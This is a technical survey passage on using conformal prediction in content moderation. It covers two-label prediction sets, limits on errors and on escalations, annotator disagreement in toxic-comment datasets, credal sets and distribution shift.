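These differences depend on the classifier's scores as well as the threshold. The thresholds for bacterial mutations and disruption of mitochondria are similar, but the bacterial mutation endpoint has about twice the share of two-label sets because the classifier gave more of that endpoint's molecules scores in the middle range.

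The 0 percent result was possible even if the classifier scored some molecules near 0.5. When both labels share one threshold, a molecule can get both only if the threshold is at least 0.5, and here it was 0.29. Scores between 0.29 and 0.71 produced empty sets, which the software filled with the more probable label. Only 3.5 percent of the calibration molecules were positive, so a system that called every molecule negative would also have stayed within the 5 percent error level. A content platform where harmful texts are equally rare could have no escalations for the same reason.

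Strømme and colleagues say that their sets carry no formal coverage guarantee. The guarantee requires calibration data that played no part in building the model, but they used the same molecules to choose the final model, adjust its probabilities and calculate the thresholds. They therefore treat the error level of 0.05 as a target. If the sets for acute oral toxicity missed exactly 5 percent of true labels, 24.5 percent (0.05/0.204) of the automatic, one-label decisions would be wrong, even with four-fifths of the molecules escalated.

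### Limiting errors among automatic decisions

Some operators care more about the error rate of automatic decisions than about coverage. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a method that limits this rate directly. They developed it for language models that answer questions. The system answers only if its uncertainty score is low enough.

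The developer first fixes a list of possible cut-offs for the uncertainty score, then counts how many calibration answers the system would accept at each cut-off and how many of those are wrong. The method adds a safety margin to the observed error rate, because the error rate in a small sample can be lower than the true rate. It then selects the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate plus the margin within the limit. If no cut-off qualifies, it reports that the limit cannot be met.

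Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10 percent, and the developer tests 20 cut-offs and accepts a 10 percent risk that the guarantee fails. If 60 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong at one cut-off, the observed error rate is 6 percent, and the simpler of the two margins adds 5.1 percentage points. The total is 11.1 percent, so the cut-off fails. If 120 of 2,000 are wrong, the observed error rate is still 6 percent, but the margin shrinks to 3.6 points. The total is then 9.6 percent, so the cut-off passes.

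The margin has to grow with the number of cut-offs, because testing more of them makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Dong and Shinnou's step-by-step algorithm leaves out this adjustment and takes its cut-offs from the calibration data. Their theorem requires the adjustment and a list of cut-offs fixed in advance, so a developer who wants the guarantee needs to follow the theorem.

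Dong and Shinnou tested the method on question answering with seven language models and found that it kept the error rate within the chosen limits. They did not test it on moderation, but the same calculation works for any system that either decides or abstains. It would suit a platform that deletes posts automatically, especially if applied only to texts that the classifier would label "harmful". In the example with 10,000 texts, such a check would have shown that 76 percent of the deletions were wrong.

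Label-conditional coverage is the better choice for a platform that mainly wants to limit the share of harmful texts published without review. A limit on automatic errors is not enough to protect readers, because a system that publishes everything can meet it when harmful texts are rare.

### Limiting the review budget

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers needs a limit on escalations. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for systems that monitor the safety of language models. A small classifier called a probe scores every input using the language model's internal activity, and the system passes some inputs to an expert, a larger and more expensive model.

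The developer chooses between two guarantees. One limits the share of inputs sent to the expert, and the method looks for the most accurate policy within that limit. The other limits the error rate of the whole system, including the expert's decisions, and the method looks for the policy with the fewest expert calls. Each guarantee holds with a probability the developer sets. The system can always meet the escalation limit by never calling the expert. The error limit may be impossible to meet, in which case the method returns no policy. The escalation limit applies to the long-run share of inputs, so reviewers may still get more cases than they can handle on a busy day.

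Pona and colleagues also question whether uncertain cases are the right ones to escalate. Calling the expert helps only if the expert does better than the probe on the input. They define the value of a call as the probability the expert assigns to the correct label minus the probability the probe assigns to it. A second small probe learns to predict this value, and the system calls the expert when the prediction is high enough.

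Two examples show how the new method differs from a rule based on uncertainty. In the first, the probe correctly rated a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the expert rated it as high-stakes with near certainty. The uncertainty rule sent the report to the expert, which made the final decision wrong. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the probe wrongly rated the conversation as low-stakes with high confidence. The uncertainty rule kept the probe's rating, while the new method sent the conversation to the expert, which corrected it.

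The comparison covered four datasets, including medical notes and conversations about online harm. With a budget of 35 percent and an expert much better than the probe, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain inputs. When the expert was worse than the probe on average, few calls to the expert were worth making, and these were harder to identify.

These results are relevant to two-label sets because a set based on a classifier's score also measures uncertainty and doesn't account for whether the reviewer will do better than the classifier. Pona and colleagues tested only AI models as experts, but human reviewers also make mistakes, and a reviewer who sees only the text may be missing the same fact as the classifier.

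Some operators need to limit both errors and escalations. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a way to control two such quantities at once. In their example, a system sets aside unfamiliar inputs and returns prediction sets for the rest. It wrongly sets aside at most 5 percent of ordinary inputs, and at least 90 percent of the sets it returns contain the true label. The method tests many pairs of thresholds and keeps only those that meet both limits with high probability.

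An operator could adapt this to require that at most 10 percent of texts go to reviewers and at most 5 percent of automatic decisions are wrong. If the classifier is weak, there may be no pair of thresholds that meets both limits. The operator would then have to hire more reviewers, accept more errors or find a better classifier.

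## Experiments on toxic comments

The idea of sending moderators the comments a classifier is least sure about predates its conformal version. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared it with the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest when the score p is 0.5.

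They trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. They tested it on more of these comments and on one million comments from about 50 English-language news sites. The system sent between 0.1 and 20 percent of comments to a simulated moderator who was always right. Their measure of success, review efficiency, is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. It determines how much review adds:

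combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + (share reviewed × review efficiency)

The plain version of BERT classified 92.3 percent of the Wikipedia comments correctly. If moderators reviewed 10 percent of comments and corrected the classifier's errors on 40 percent of those, combined accuracy would be 96.3 percent.

Reviewing the most uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also improved the combined system's AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment ranks above a random non-toxic one, by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review strategy improved AUROC more than switching to any of the more advanced classifiers. Comments with the highest toxicity scores are mostly toxic, so moderators who review them first mostly confirm correct decisions.

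Review by toxicity score gave the higher combined accuracy only when moderators reviewed more than about 10 percent of the Wikipedia comments. The classifier wrongly flagged more comments than it missed, and moderators working down from the highest scores eventually reached those false alarms.

Conformal prediction with a single threshold gives both labels to the comments with scores closest to 0.5. With the same classifier and number of reviews, moderators therefore see the same comments as they would under review by uncertainty.

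### Two-label sets on Civil Comments

To measure disagreement between annotators, Villate-Castillo and colleagues (*Neurocomputing*, 2025) selected comments with at least ten annotators from about two million Civil Comments texts. This left 315,685 comments for training, 33,611 for validation and calibration, and 38,855 for testing. The selection also raised the share of toxic comments from 7.9 to 38.5 percent, so the test comments do not resemble an ordinary comment stream.

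The majority vote decided each comment's true label. To measure annotator disagreement, they took the share a of annotators who called the comment toxic and calculated

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

Disagreement is 0 if all ten annotators agree, 0.8 if they split six to four, and 1 if they split evenly. Most of the comments fell between 0.4 and 0.8, which means 20 to 40 percent of annotators disagreed with the majority.

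The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which called a comment toxic if its score was at least 0.5. With an error level of 0.10, Villate-Castillo and colleagues built prediction sets in three ways:

- The least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC) uses one threshold for both labels.
- Class-conditional LAC uses a separate threshold for each label. The printed formula has its inequality the wrong way round, but the text gives the usual rule, which includes a label if its nonconformity is below that label's threshold.
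- Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the rate of missed labels. The loss here was the share of true labels missing from the sets.

Each comment has only one true label, so the third method limits the same quantity as the first, and their results are almost identical. The table shows the results for the plain classifier, a DistilBERT model trained only on the majority labels.

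| Method | Coverage | Two-label comments the classifier had wrong | F1 on one-label comments | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.901 | 40.8% | 0.805 | 0.277 |
| A threshold for each label | 0.90 | 35.3% | 0.829 | 0.242 |
| Risk control | 0.901 | 40.8% | 0.805 | 0.276 |

Coverage of 0.90 confirms that the calibration worked, but it does not show whether the two-label sets went to the right comments.

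The second column is the same measure as review efficiency. With one threshold, moderators would correct the classifier on 41 percent of the comments they saw. This is a fairly good result, because even random guessing on these comments would be wrong only half the time. Separate thresholds gave a lower figure, probably because guaranteeing 90 percent coverage for each label requires a wider band of scores. The extra comments lie further from 0.5, where the classifier is more often right.

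The F1 score combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are flagged. The classifier scored 0.716 on all comments and 0.805 on those whose prediction set contained one label. It is therefore more reliable on the comments it would decide alone, but the improvement comes from leaving the harder comments to people.

The results tables don't include the share of comments that got both labels, which determines the moderators' workload, but its range follows from the other figures. If the F1 score refers to toxic comments, as it usually does, the classifier got between 17 and 31 percent of all comments wrong. Coverage was 0.901 and no sets were empty, so one-label sets account for 9.9 percentage points of this. The remaining errors were on two-label comments, and the classifier got 41 percent of those comments wrong. Between about a sixth and a half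 of all comments must therefore have had two-label sets, and between 12 and 20 percent of the automatic decisions must have been wrong.

### Disagreement that the classifier misses

The last column of the table is the most relevant to borderline cases. A correlation of 0.28 means that annotators tended to disagree more about comments with both labels, but the tendency was weak. If 30 percent of comments had both labels, their average disagreement would be about 0.6 standard deviations above that of the rest. Whether a comment has both labels explains about 8 percent of the variation in disagreement, or 6 percent with separate thresholds.

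Villate-Castillo and colleagues also counted a comment as ambiguous if annotators' disagreement about it reached a chosen limit, and checked how many ambiguous comments had two-label sets. With the plain classifier, at most about 45 percent did. Most ambiguous comments got a single label, so a system relying on two-label sets would have decided them without review. A lower error level would have widened the band of scores that get both labels and caught more ambiguous comments, but also sent moderators more comments on which annotators agreed.

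Training on majority votes helps explain the gap. Suppose annotators regularly split six to four in favour of "toxic" on a certain kind of insult. Every such comment is labelled toxic in the training data, so a good classifier learns to give it a score near 1. That score correctly predicts the majority's verdict but doesn't reflect the four annotators who disagreed. Calibrating on the same labels cannot recover their disagreement, which raises the question of what should count as the true label.

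This is why Villate-Castillo and colleagues added predicted disagreement as a second trigger for review. A conformal method for numerical predictions puts an interval around each prediction, and the comment goes to a moderator if the upper end exceeds the limit. They tried this with two separate networks and with one network that learned both tasks.

The second trigger correlated more strongly with disagreement, at about 0.46 in the better versions. But disagreement is hard to predict from the text. In the simplest version, the intervals had to be about 0.64 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. A predicted disagreement of 0.5 therefore gave an interval from 0.18 to 0.82. At a setting that caught 85 percent of the ambiguous comments, this version also flagged about 56 percent of the others.

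One variant flagged 95 percent of the ambiguous comments and 43 percent of the others. Its intervals contained the true disagreement only 79 percent of the time, below the intended 90 percent.

Learning both tasks in one network made little difference to the two-label sets. With one threshold, their correlation with disagreement rose from 0.277 to at most 0.283. Villate-Castillo and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared network identifies borderline cases better, but a gain of 0.006 is weak evidence for that. The shared network's practical advantage is that it needs less computation than two separate ones.

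How well uncertainty tracks disagreement also depends on the classifier. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 Civil Comments texts, a sample that overrepresents disputed comments. The model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04). The model gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to one sarcastic comment that only 30 percent of raters had called toxic. Specialist toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, did much better on a smaller sample, where their uncertainty helped identify the comments that divided raters.

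Yadav partly remedied this by asking the cheap model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and averaging its uncertainty over the answers. This average correlated with disagreement at 0.60. Its advantage over the model's ordinary uncertainty was much smaller on the other sample, and it was worse at predicting which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes. Platforms may therefore need one signal to catch serious errors and another to catch disputed comments. The developer has to choose the signal, because conformal prediction only sets a threshold on it.

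Disagreement between annotators can also follow social groups. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai et al., 2025) used conformal prediction to measure how uncertain 11 moderation models were about labels from women and non-white annotators. Some models predicted the labels of minority groups accurately but with low confidence. If uncertain comments go to human reviewers, they could receive many that such a model would have labelled as those annotators did. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) applies this approach to individual annotators, with a separate nonconformity score for each combination of model, annotator and text.

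### A separate decision for each kind of toxicity

Platforms often want to know what kind of toxicity a comment contains. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) uses a separate conformal predictor for each label to build prediction sets for this purpose. Örnbratt's master's thesis on the same approach, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025), gives the details.

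The data were 159,571 Wikipedia comments, about 10 percent of them toxic. Annotators had marked the toxic ones with one or more of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, insult, obscene, threat and identity hate. Örnbratt added a seventh label, "non-toxic", for all the others. BERT scored each comment separately for each label, and each label's threshold came from the calibration comments with that label.

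A comment can be both obscene and an insult, so a set with several labels does not necessarily indicate uncertainty. The toxic comments had an average of 2.1 true labels each. The equivalent of a set containing both "safe" and "harmful" is one that contains "non-toxic" and any of the six toxic labels, since no comment can truly have both. Örnbratt treats such sets as uncertain cases, but the results give only the number of labels in each set. A set of three labels could be "toxic, obscene, insult", which is clearly toxic, or "non-toxic, toxic, insult", which is uncertain.

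Örnbratt tried error levels from 0.001 to 0.5 and two data splits, one with 60 percent of the comments for training and 15 percent for calibration, the other with 20 percent for training and 60 percent for calibration. Coverage stayed close to its target with both splits. At an error level of 0.01, the classifier with less training data produced sets with 0.2 more labels on average, and some of its sets contained all seven labels. More calibration data made the thresholds more stable but did not make up for a weaker classifier.

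The system abstains when a set is empty, and Örnbratt suggests sending those comments to a person. How often it abstains depends heavily on the error level. At 0.01 and 0.02, every set contained at least one label, so the system would never have abstained, even on doubtful comments. Empty sets first appeared at 0.05, with the better-trained classifier, and at 0.2 both classifiers produced many.

Many of the empty sets at an error level of 0.2 probably had little to do with uncertainty in the classifier's predictions. At that level, the method has to leave "non-toxic" out of about a fifth of the sets for harmless comments, although the classifier was right about that label on roughly 97 percent of all comments. The method omits the label where its score is lowest, but many of these scores would still be high because the classifier is so accurate. If no toxic label qualifies either, the set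 is empty, and a moderator receives the comment despite good evidence that it is harmless.

Rare labels caused a different problem, because few calibration comments had them. To get a guarantee that would hold for 95 percent of calibration sets, Örnbratt used the same correction as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, counting only the calibration comments with the given label. The table shows how much the correction adds to the error level in the first division of the data.

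| Label | Calibration comments | Added to the error level |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 21,515 | 0.8 points |
| Toxic | 2,294 | 2.6 points |
| Obscene | 1,263 | 3.4 points |
| Insult | 1,200 | 3.5 points |
| Severe toxic | 259 | 7.6 points |
| Identity hate | 209 | 8.5 points |
| Threat | 62 | 15.5 points |

For threats, the guarantee could not go below an error level of 15.5 percent, which Örnbratt admits may be very hard to justify in content moderation. Threats are also among the most important comments for a platform to catch. The second data split had 289 threats for calibration, which reduces the correction to 7.2 points.

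Part of the difficulty is that this correction is strict. With the exact calculation from the beta distribution, 62 threats are enough to guarantee an error level of 4.7 percent with the same 95 percent confidence. The ordinary guarantee, which averages over calibration sets, can go down to 1/63, or 1.6 percent. But reaching either level would require setting the threshold at the lowest score the classifier gave to any calibration threat. If that was a score of 0.02 for a veiled remark, every comment scoring at least 0.02 would get the label "threat", and moderators would have to check many harmless ones.

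Örnbratt suggests automating the common, clear cases and leaving rare labels to people. Such a system would still need a way to find the threats it should send to people.

### What a two-label set tells a reviewer

The moderation experiments used no human reviewers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use prediction sets, although not in moderation. In the main experiment, 450 paid participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments or types of names in Wikipedia sentences, with 10 or 20 possible labels per task. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most probable labels, and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set had matching coverage.

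Participants given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three-label sets in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent. When Cresswell and colleagues made the conformal sets for emotions larger without changing the model, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. The sets did not consistently make people faster, perhaps because reading them also takes time.

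Little of this benefit carries over to two-label sets in moderation. A set of two emotions out of ten rules out eight options, while a set containing both "safe" and "harmful" rules out none. It tells the reviewer only that the case is open, which they could have guessed because the comment was in the queue. The one-label sets, which helped people most in the experiment, belong to comments that the reviewer never sees.

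The software could show the reviewer which label it rates as more probable, but this would be a weak hint, because that label was right for only about 59 percent of the two-label comments in Villate-Castillo and colleagues' results. The hint could also do harm. Cresswell and colleagues found that when the model did badly on a type of object, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

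Set size predicted which examples people would find hard. Participants who had no help, and so never saw a set, were also less accurate on the examples for which the model produced larger sets. This supports using the sets to decide where people should spend their time. But reviewers would then receive the cases they are most likely to get wrong, whereas the simulation by Kivlichan and colleagues assumes a moderator who never errs. On emotions, the model's first choice was right 67.2 percent of the time, more often than participants with any kind of help.

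Moderators would need more than the prediction set to decide well. A system with two triggers could at least show them which one flagged the comment. If the classifier was unsure, they might read the rest of the conversation, and if annotators would probably disagree, they might consult the platform's rules or ask a colleague.

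## Which label counts as true when annotators disagree

Suppose 11 of 20 annotators call a comment toxic and the other 9 do not. The "true label" in the coverage guarantee is whatever kind of label the developer puts in the calibration set. The guarantee holds as long as new texts would be labeled in the same way.

### Three meanings of "true label"

Most developers use the majority vote, as Villate-Castillo and colleagues did for Civil Comments. The comment then counts as toxic, just as if all 20 annotators had agreed. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) covers the problem with this choice and lists the rules behind several well-known datasets. ImageNet uses majority votes. COCO, another collection of photographs, lists an object as present if any one of eight annotators marked it. Under COCO's rule, a comment would count as toxic if a single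 annotator marked it as toxic.

The true label can also be the label that a randomly chosen annotator gives the comment. That label is "toxic" with probability 0.55 and "non-toxic" with probability 0.45. This meaning fits Perspective's definition of its score as the likelihood that someone will perceive a text as toxic.

Finally, a developer can treat the whole distribution of labels as the truth, here 55 percent "toxic" and 45 percent "non-toxic". *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) takes this approach by asking models to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label. It separately tests how well they predict the majority label. When the truth is a pair of percentages, an ordinary prediction set cannot contain it.

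All three definitions describe what annotators do, and leave open whether a borderline case has a true label when the word is vague. They also depend on who the annotators are. If the 20 are a random sample from a larger population, the share of that population who would call the comment toxic could plausibly be from 34 to 74 percent. Even if that share were 45 percent, a majority of a 20-person panel would call the comment toxic about a quarter of the time.

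### Two classifiers that both meet their guarantee

In a hypothetical stream of comments, annotators agree unanimously on 60 percent and split 11 to 9, in either direction, on the other 40 percent. One classifier predicts majority votes perfectly, so it scores every comment 0 or 1. Every majority label then has a nonconformity of 0, so the threshold is 0 and each prediction set contains only the majority label. A comment with 11 toxic votes out of 20 gets "toxic" alone.

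Another classifier predicts a random annotator's label as well as possible, and scores the same comment 0.55. Its developer calibrates on one randomly chosen annotator's label per comment. Of these labels, 60 percent have a nonconformity of 0. Another 22 percent come from the larger side of a split and have a nonconformity of 0.45, while 18 percent come from the smaller side and have 0.55. At an error level of 0.10, the threshold must cover at least 90 percent of the labels, so it is 0.55. The prediction set for the comment then contains both labels, as does the set for every other comment on which annotators split.

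Both systems meet their guarantee, but for different labels. The majority-vote system's one-label sets contain a random annotator's label only 82 percent of the time (60 + 22), so its 90 percent guarantee does not apply to readers' reactions.

Recalibrating the majority-vote classifier on random annotators' labels would restore the coverage, but it would also make the prediction sets uninformative. The classifier scores every comment 0 or 1, so the 18 percent of labels that disagree with the majority have a nonconformity of 1. Because that share exceeds the error level of 0.10, the threshold becomes 1 and every comment gets both labels, even when all its annotators agreed. A developer who wants two-label sets to reflect disagreement therefore has to train the classifier on labels that show it.

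### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and Stutz and colleagues measured how much coverage these classifiers can lose. They distinguish coverage of the majority label (voted coverage) from coverage of the labels experts assign (aggregated coverage). For the comment with 11 toxic votes, a set containing only "toxic" has an aggregated coverage of 0.55, and a set with both labels has 1. Calibrating on majority votes guarantees only voted coverage.

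Their alternative, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, works with any classifier that returns probabilities:

1. The developer turns the annotations of each calibration text into label shares, such as 0.55 and 0.45.
2. The method draws m labels at random from those shares. Ten draws for this comment might produce "toxic" six times and "non-toxic" four times.
3. It computes the nonconformity of each drawn label. If the classifier scores the comment 0.55, this gives six values of 0.45 and four of 0.55.
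4. It sorts the values from all n calibration texts together and sets the threshold to the value in position ⌈m(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 500 calibration texts, ten draws per text and an error level of 0.10, the threshold is the 4,509th smallest of the 5,000 values. With one draw per text, the formula is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction.

Drawing one label for each calibration text keeps the ordinary guarantee that aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α, but the threshold depends on which labels are drawn. Drawing m labels per text makes the threshold more stable, but each calibration text then appears m times and the new text only once, so the texts are no longer exchangeable. For two or more draws, Stutz and colleagues could prove only that coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 80 percent when α = 0.10. The factor of two allows for the worst case when averaging the results of tests that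 share data. In their experiments, average coverage stayed close to 1 − α.

A developer who needs a stronger guarantee can set aside part of the calibration set and use it to correct the averaged results. Coverage is then at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), where α is the error level and δ is the accepted risk that the correction is based on an unlucky sample. With α at 0.10 and δ at 0.01, coverage is at least 89.1 percent.

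The main test was on skin conditions, where confirming a diagnosis could require invasive tests. The data covered 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible. A condition earned 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and tied conditions shared the points. Each condition's share was its points divided by the total.

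Stutz and colleagues chose a coverage target of 73 percent to match the accuracy of the underlying classifier's three best guesses. When they calibrated on the top-ranked condition alone, the sets contained only 62 percent of what the experts had assigned. Some sets left out highly plausible conditions, and one omitted melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that experts had listed. Monte Carlo calibration with ten draws reached the target on average over 100 random splits, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

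In moderation, a one-label set can grow only by taking in the other label, so the extra coverage would mean more comments for reviewers.

Aggregated coverage is also an average over texts. In the imagined stream, an error level of 0.20 lowers the second classifier's threshold to 0.45. The comment with 11 toxic votes then gets a prediction set containing only "toxic", even though nine annotators disagree. This can happen because the unanimous comments keep average coverage above 80 percent.

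### Predicting how opinion divides

Monte Carlo calibration changes which comments get both labels, but a two-label set still has more than one possible cause. Annotators may be evenly split, or the model may be unable to predict how they would vote. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the labels, any of which could be the true one, can distinguish these cases.

With two labels, the share of annotators who would say "toxic" fully describes a distribution, so a credal set is usually an interval of shares. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) say that a larger credal set means the model's estimate of the distribution is less certain, and a set closer to 50% means the labels are more evenly divided.

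Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, use entropy to measure both properties. For two labels, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The lowest entropy in the credal set measures the disagreement that further training would not remove. The gap between the lowest and highest entropy measures the uncertainty due to the model's limited training. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether uncertainty can be split cleanly into these two parts, but the measure separates the cases in this invented example.

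| Share who would say "toxic" | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 | Nearly everyone would say "non-toxic" |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | Opinion is almost evenly split |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 | The model does not know how opinion is split |

A conformal classifier could label each of the comments in the last two rows both "safe" and "harmful". More annotations would help with the comment in the last row, whereas the platform already knows that people disagree about the one above it.

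Javanmardi and colleagues build credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, by applying conformal prediction to distributions instead of labels. They train a model on texts that many people have labelled, to predict what share of annotators choose each label. Nonconformity can be the distance between the predicted and actual shares. If the calibration threshold is 0.15 and the model predicts a share of 0.55 for "harmful", the credal set covers shares from 0.40 to 0.70. The set contains the annotators' true distribution with a probability of at least 1 − α.

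However, distance alone cannot show when the model has seen few similar texts in training. Every comment gets an interval that extends 0.15 in each direction, cut off only at 0 and 1, whether the comment resembles thousands of training texts or none. A second version avoids this by having the model predict how probable each possible share is. The credal set contains the shares whose probability is high enough relative to that of the most probable share.

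For example, suppose the most probable share is 0.55 and the threshold admits every share at least a tenth as probable. If the model's predicted distribution is as narrow as 100 labels for the comment would justify, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.65. If it is only as narrow as four labels would justify, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.93. This works only if the distribution is wider for unfamiliar texts, which the coverage guarantee does not ensure.

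Javanmardi and colleagues tested their methods on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They used 3,113 pairs on which an earlier panel of five had split, each labeled by 100 people. Average coverage of the label distributions met or exceeded the target.

The construction by Caprio and colleagues is less suited to finding split opinion. It scores a distribution by the average probability that the classifier gives to labels drawn from it, and keeps every distribution that scores above a threshold. In both dermatology cases they worked through, each with three risk levels, the credal set included the possibility that every expert would say "medium", so the lowest entropy was 0 and all the uncertainty counted as ignorance.

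An average of this kind is always highest for a distribution that puts all its weight on the label the classifier scores highest. Any non-empty credal set therefore includes a distribution in which all annotators agree, so its lowest entropy is 0. If the classifier scores a comment exactly 0.5, all distributions get the same score, so the credal set contains either all of them or none, and can never be a narrow interval around an even split.

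Credal sets also require many annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that estimates of disagreement from few annotations are biased. If a population would split 55 to 45 on a comment, three random members all agree 26 percent of the time, which makes the comment look clear-cut.

Javanmardi and colleagues show how to extend the guarantee from the panel's shares to the population's by lowering the error level slightly and widening the interval to allow for sampling error. With distance as the measure and an allowance that holds 95 percent of the time, a panel of 20 would require adding about 0.23 at each end, and a panel of 100 about 0.10. In their simulations, the intervals usually covered the true distribution without this correction, even with one label per example, but the thresholds were higher with fewer labels.

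Current practice uses simpler methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, June 2026) applies conformal prediction to language models that tutor pupils and review research papers. It uses Monte Carlo conformal prediction where an item has several labels and ordinary conformal prediction otherwise, as with the tutoring data, which had only one label per item.

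At an error level of 0.05, the average set contained 77 percent of the possible tutoring strategies. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, it contained 64 percent of the possible review scores. Sets this wide can do harm if a system plans for the worst option in them. This rule made the tutoring model's responses worse because more than half the sets included weak strategies, such as simply telling the pupil the solution. Daheim and Gurevych urge researchers to collect several labels for each item.

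### Careless labels and missing context

All these methods treat disagreement as information about the text, but some disagreement has other causes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and classifies the resulting disagreement as noise that better instructions or corrections can usually remove. It classifies disagreement as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

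Random annotator errors can make prediction sets useless if the sets are calibrated on individual labels. Suppose every comment is perfectly clear, but annotators pick a label at random 12 percent of the time. Half of those picks are wrong, so 6 percent of all labels are wrong. At an error level of 0.05, the sets have to cover some of these mistakes. If the classifier has learned the exact share of annotators who choose each label, every comment's set would contain both labels. The best argument for using majority votes is that they would remove nearly all of the mistakes.

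Random clicking is a poor explanation for an 11 to 9 split. If all the careful annotators agreed, 90 percent of annotators would have to click at random to bring the majority label's expected share down to 55 percent. A 17 to 3 split would require only 30 percent. Carelessness is therefore a more plausible explanation for mild disagreement than for a nearly even split.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared answers from AI systems. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements. That share could differ for toxic comments, where annotators may work faster or get less guidance.

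*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that much of the research on disagreement overlooks that labels contain both signal and noise. Several methods try to separate the two. For example, in *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain each label and later to judge whether each explanation supported its label. They counted a label without a valid explanation as an error, and different labels with valid explanations as real variation. GPT-4 was better at finding the errors than the other automatic systems, but worse than people.

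Asking for explanations slows labelling, so a statistical method may be more practical for a large platform. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On artificial data, its model recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. If the nine people who called the comment non-toxic mostly shared a background, the model could treat their view as a real difference of opinion.

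In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) model several sources of variation in labels, including item difficulty, annotator bias and passing noise. Their model allows either one truth shared by everyone or a separate truth for each person, and it includes a test of which assumption fits a task better. A majority vote is a reasonable way to estimate a shared truth, but it discards correct answers if each person has their own.

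Missing context is harder to deal with, because careful annotators can disagree for good reasons when they have to guess what they were not shown. "You'll pay for this" is a threat in a quarrel and a reminder in a conversation about lunch. Annotators who see only the sentence may split evenly, but they might all agree if they saw the conversation. A platform can test this by having people relabel a sample of the disputed comments with the whole thread visible.

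Agreement among annotators can also be misleading. For *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), Walls, Barry and colleagues collected labels from eight astronomers for 1,256 galaxy images. Several astronomers reported that when an image was too coarse to judge, they chose the same class by default. Some doubtful galaxies therefore got unanimous labels, and the thresholds may have been too low to give the promised coverage. Walls and colleagues could not check this, because nobody knows the galaxies' true shapes.

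Moderators who give commenters the benefit of the doubt would create the same problem by agreeing on "non-toxic" for comments they were all unsure about. Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are and using the answers to weight the labels. A comment that 20 unsure people called non-toxic would no longer look like a clear case.

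## What distribution shift does to the sets, and repairs that need no new labels

A developer calculates the thresholds from past texts, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies if later texts differ from those. How much coverage falls depends on what changed, and operators can correct for some changes without labelling new texts.

### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of texts changes but moderators would still label any given text as before, for example when users start arguing about an election or spelling insults with symbols. It can lower both average and label-conditional coverage, because the classifier may give new harmful texts lower harm scores than those in the calibration set.

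The proportion of harmful texts can also change while the harmful texts look the same, as when trolls flood a forum with the usual insults. This is called label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) study it in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, and give the example of a pandemic, when more people have a disease but its symptoms stay the same.

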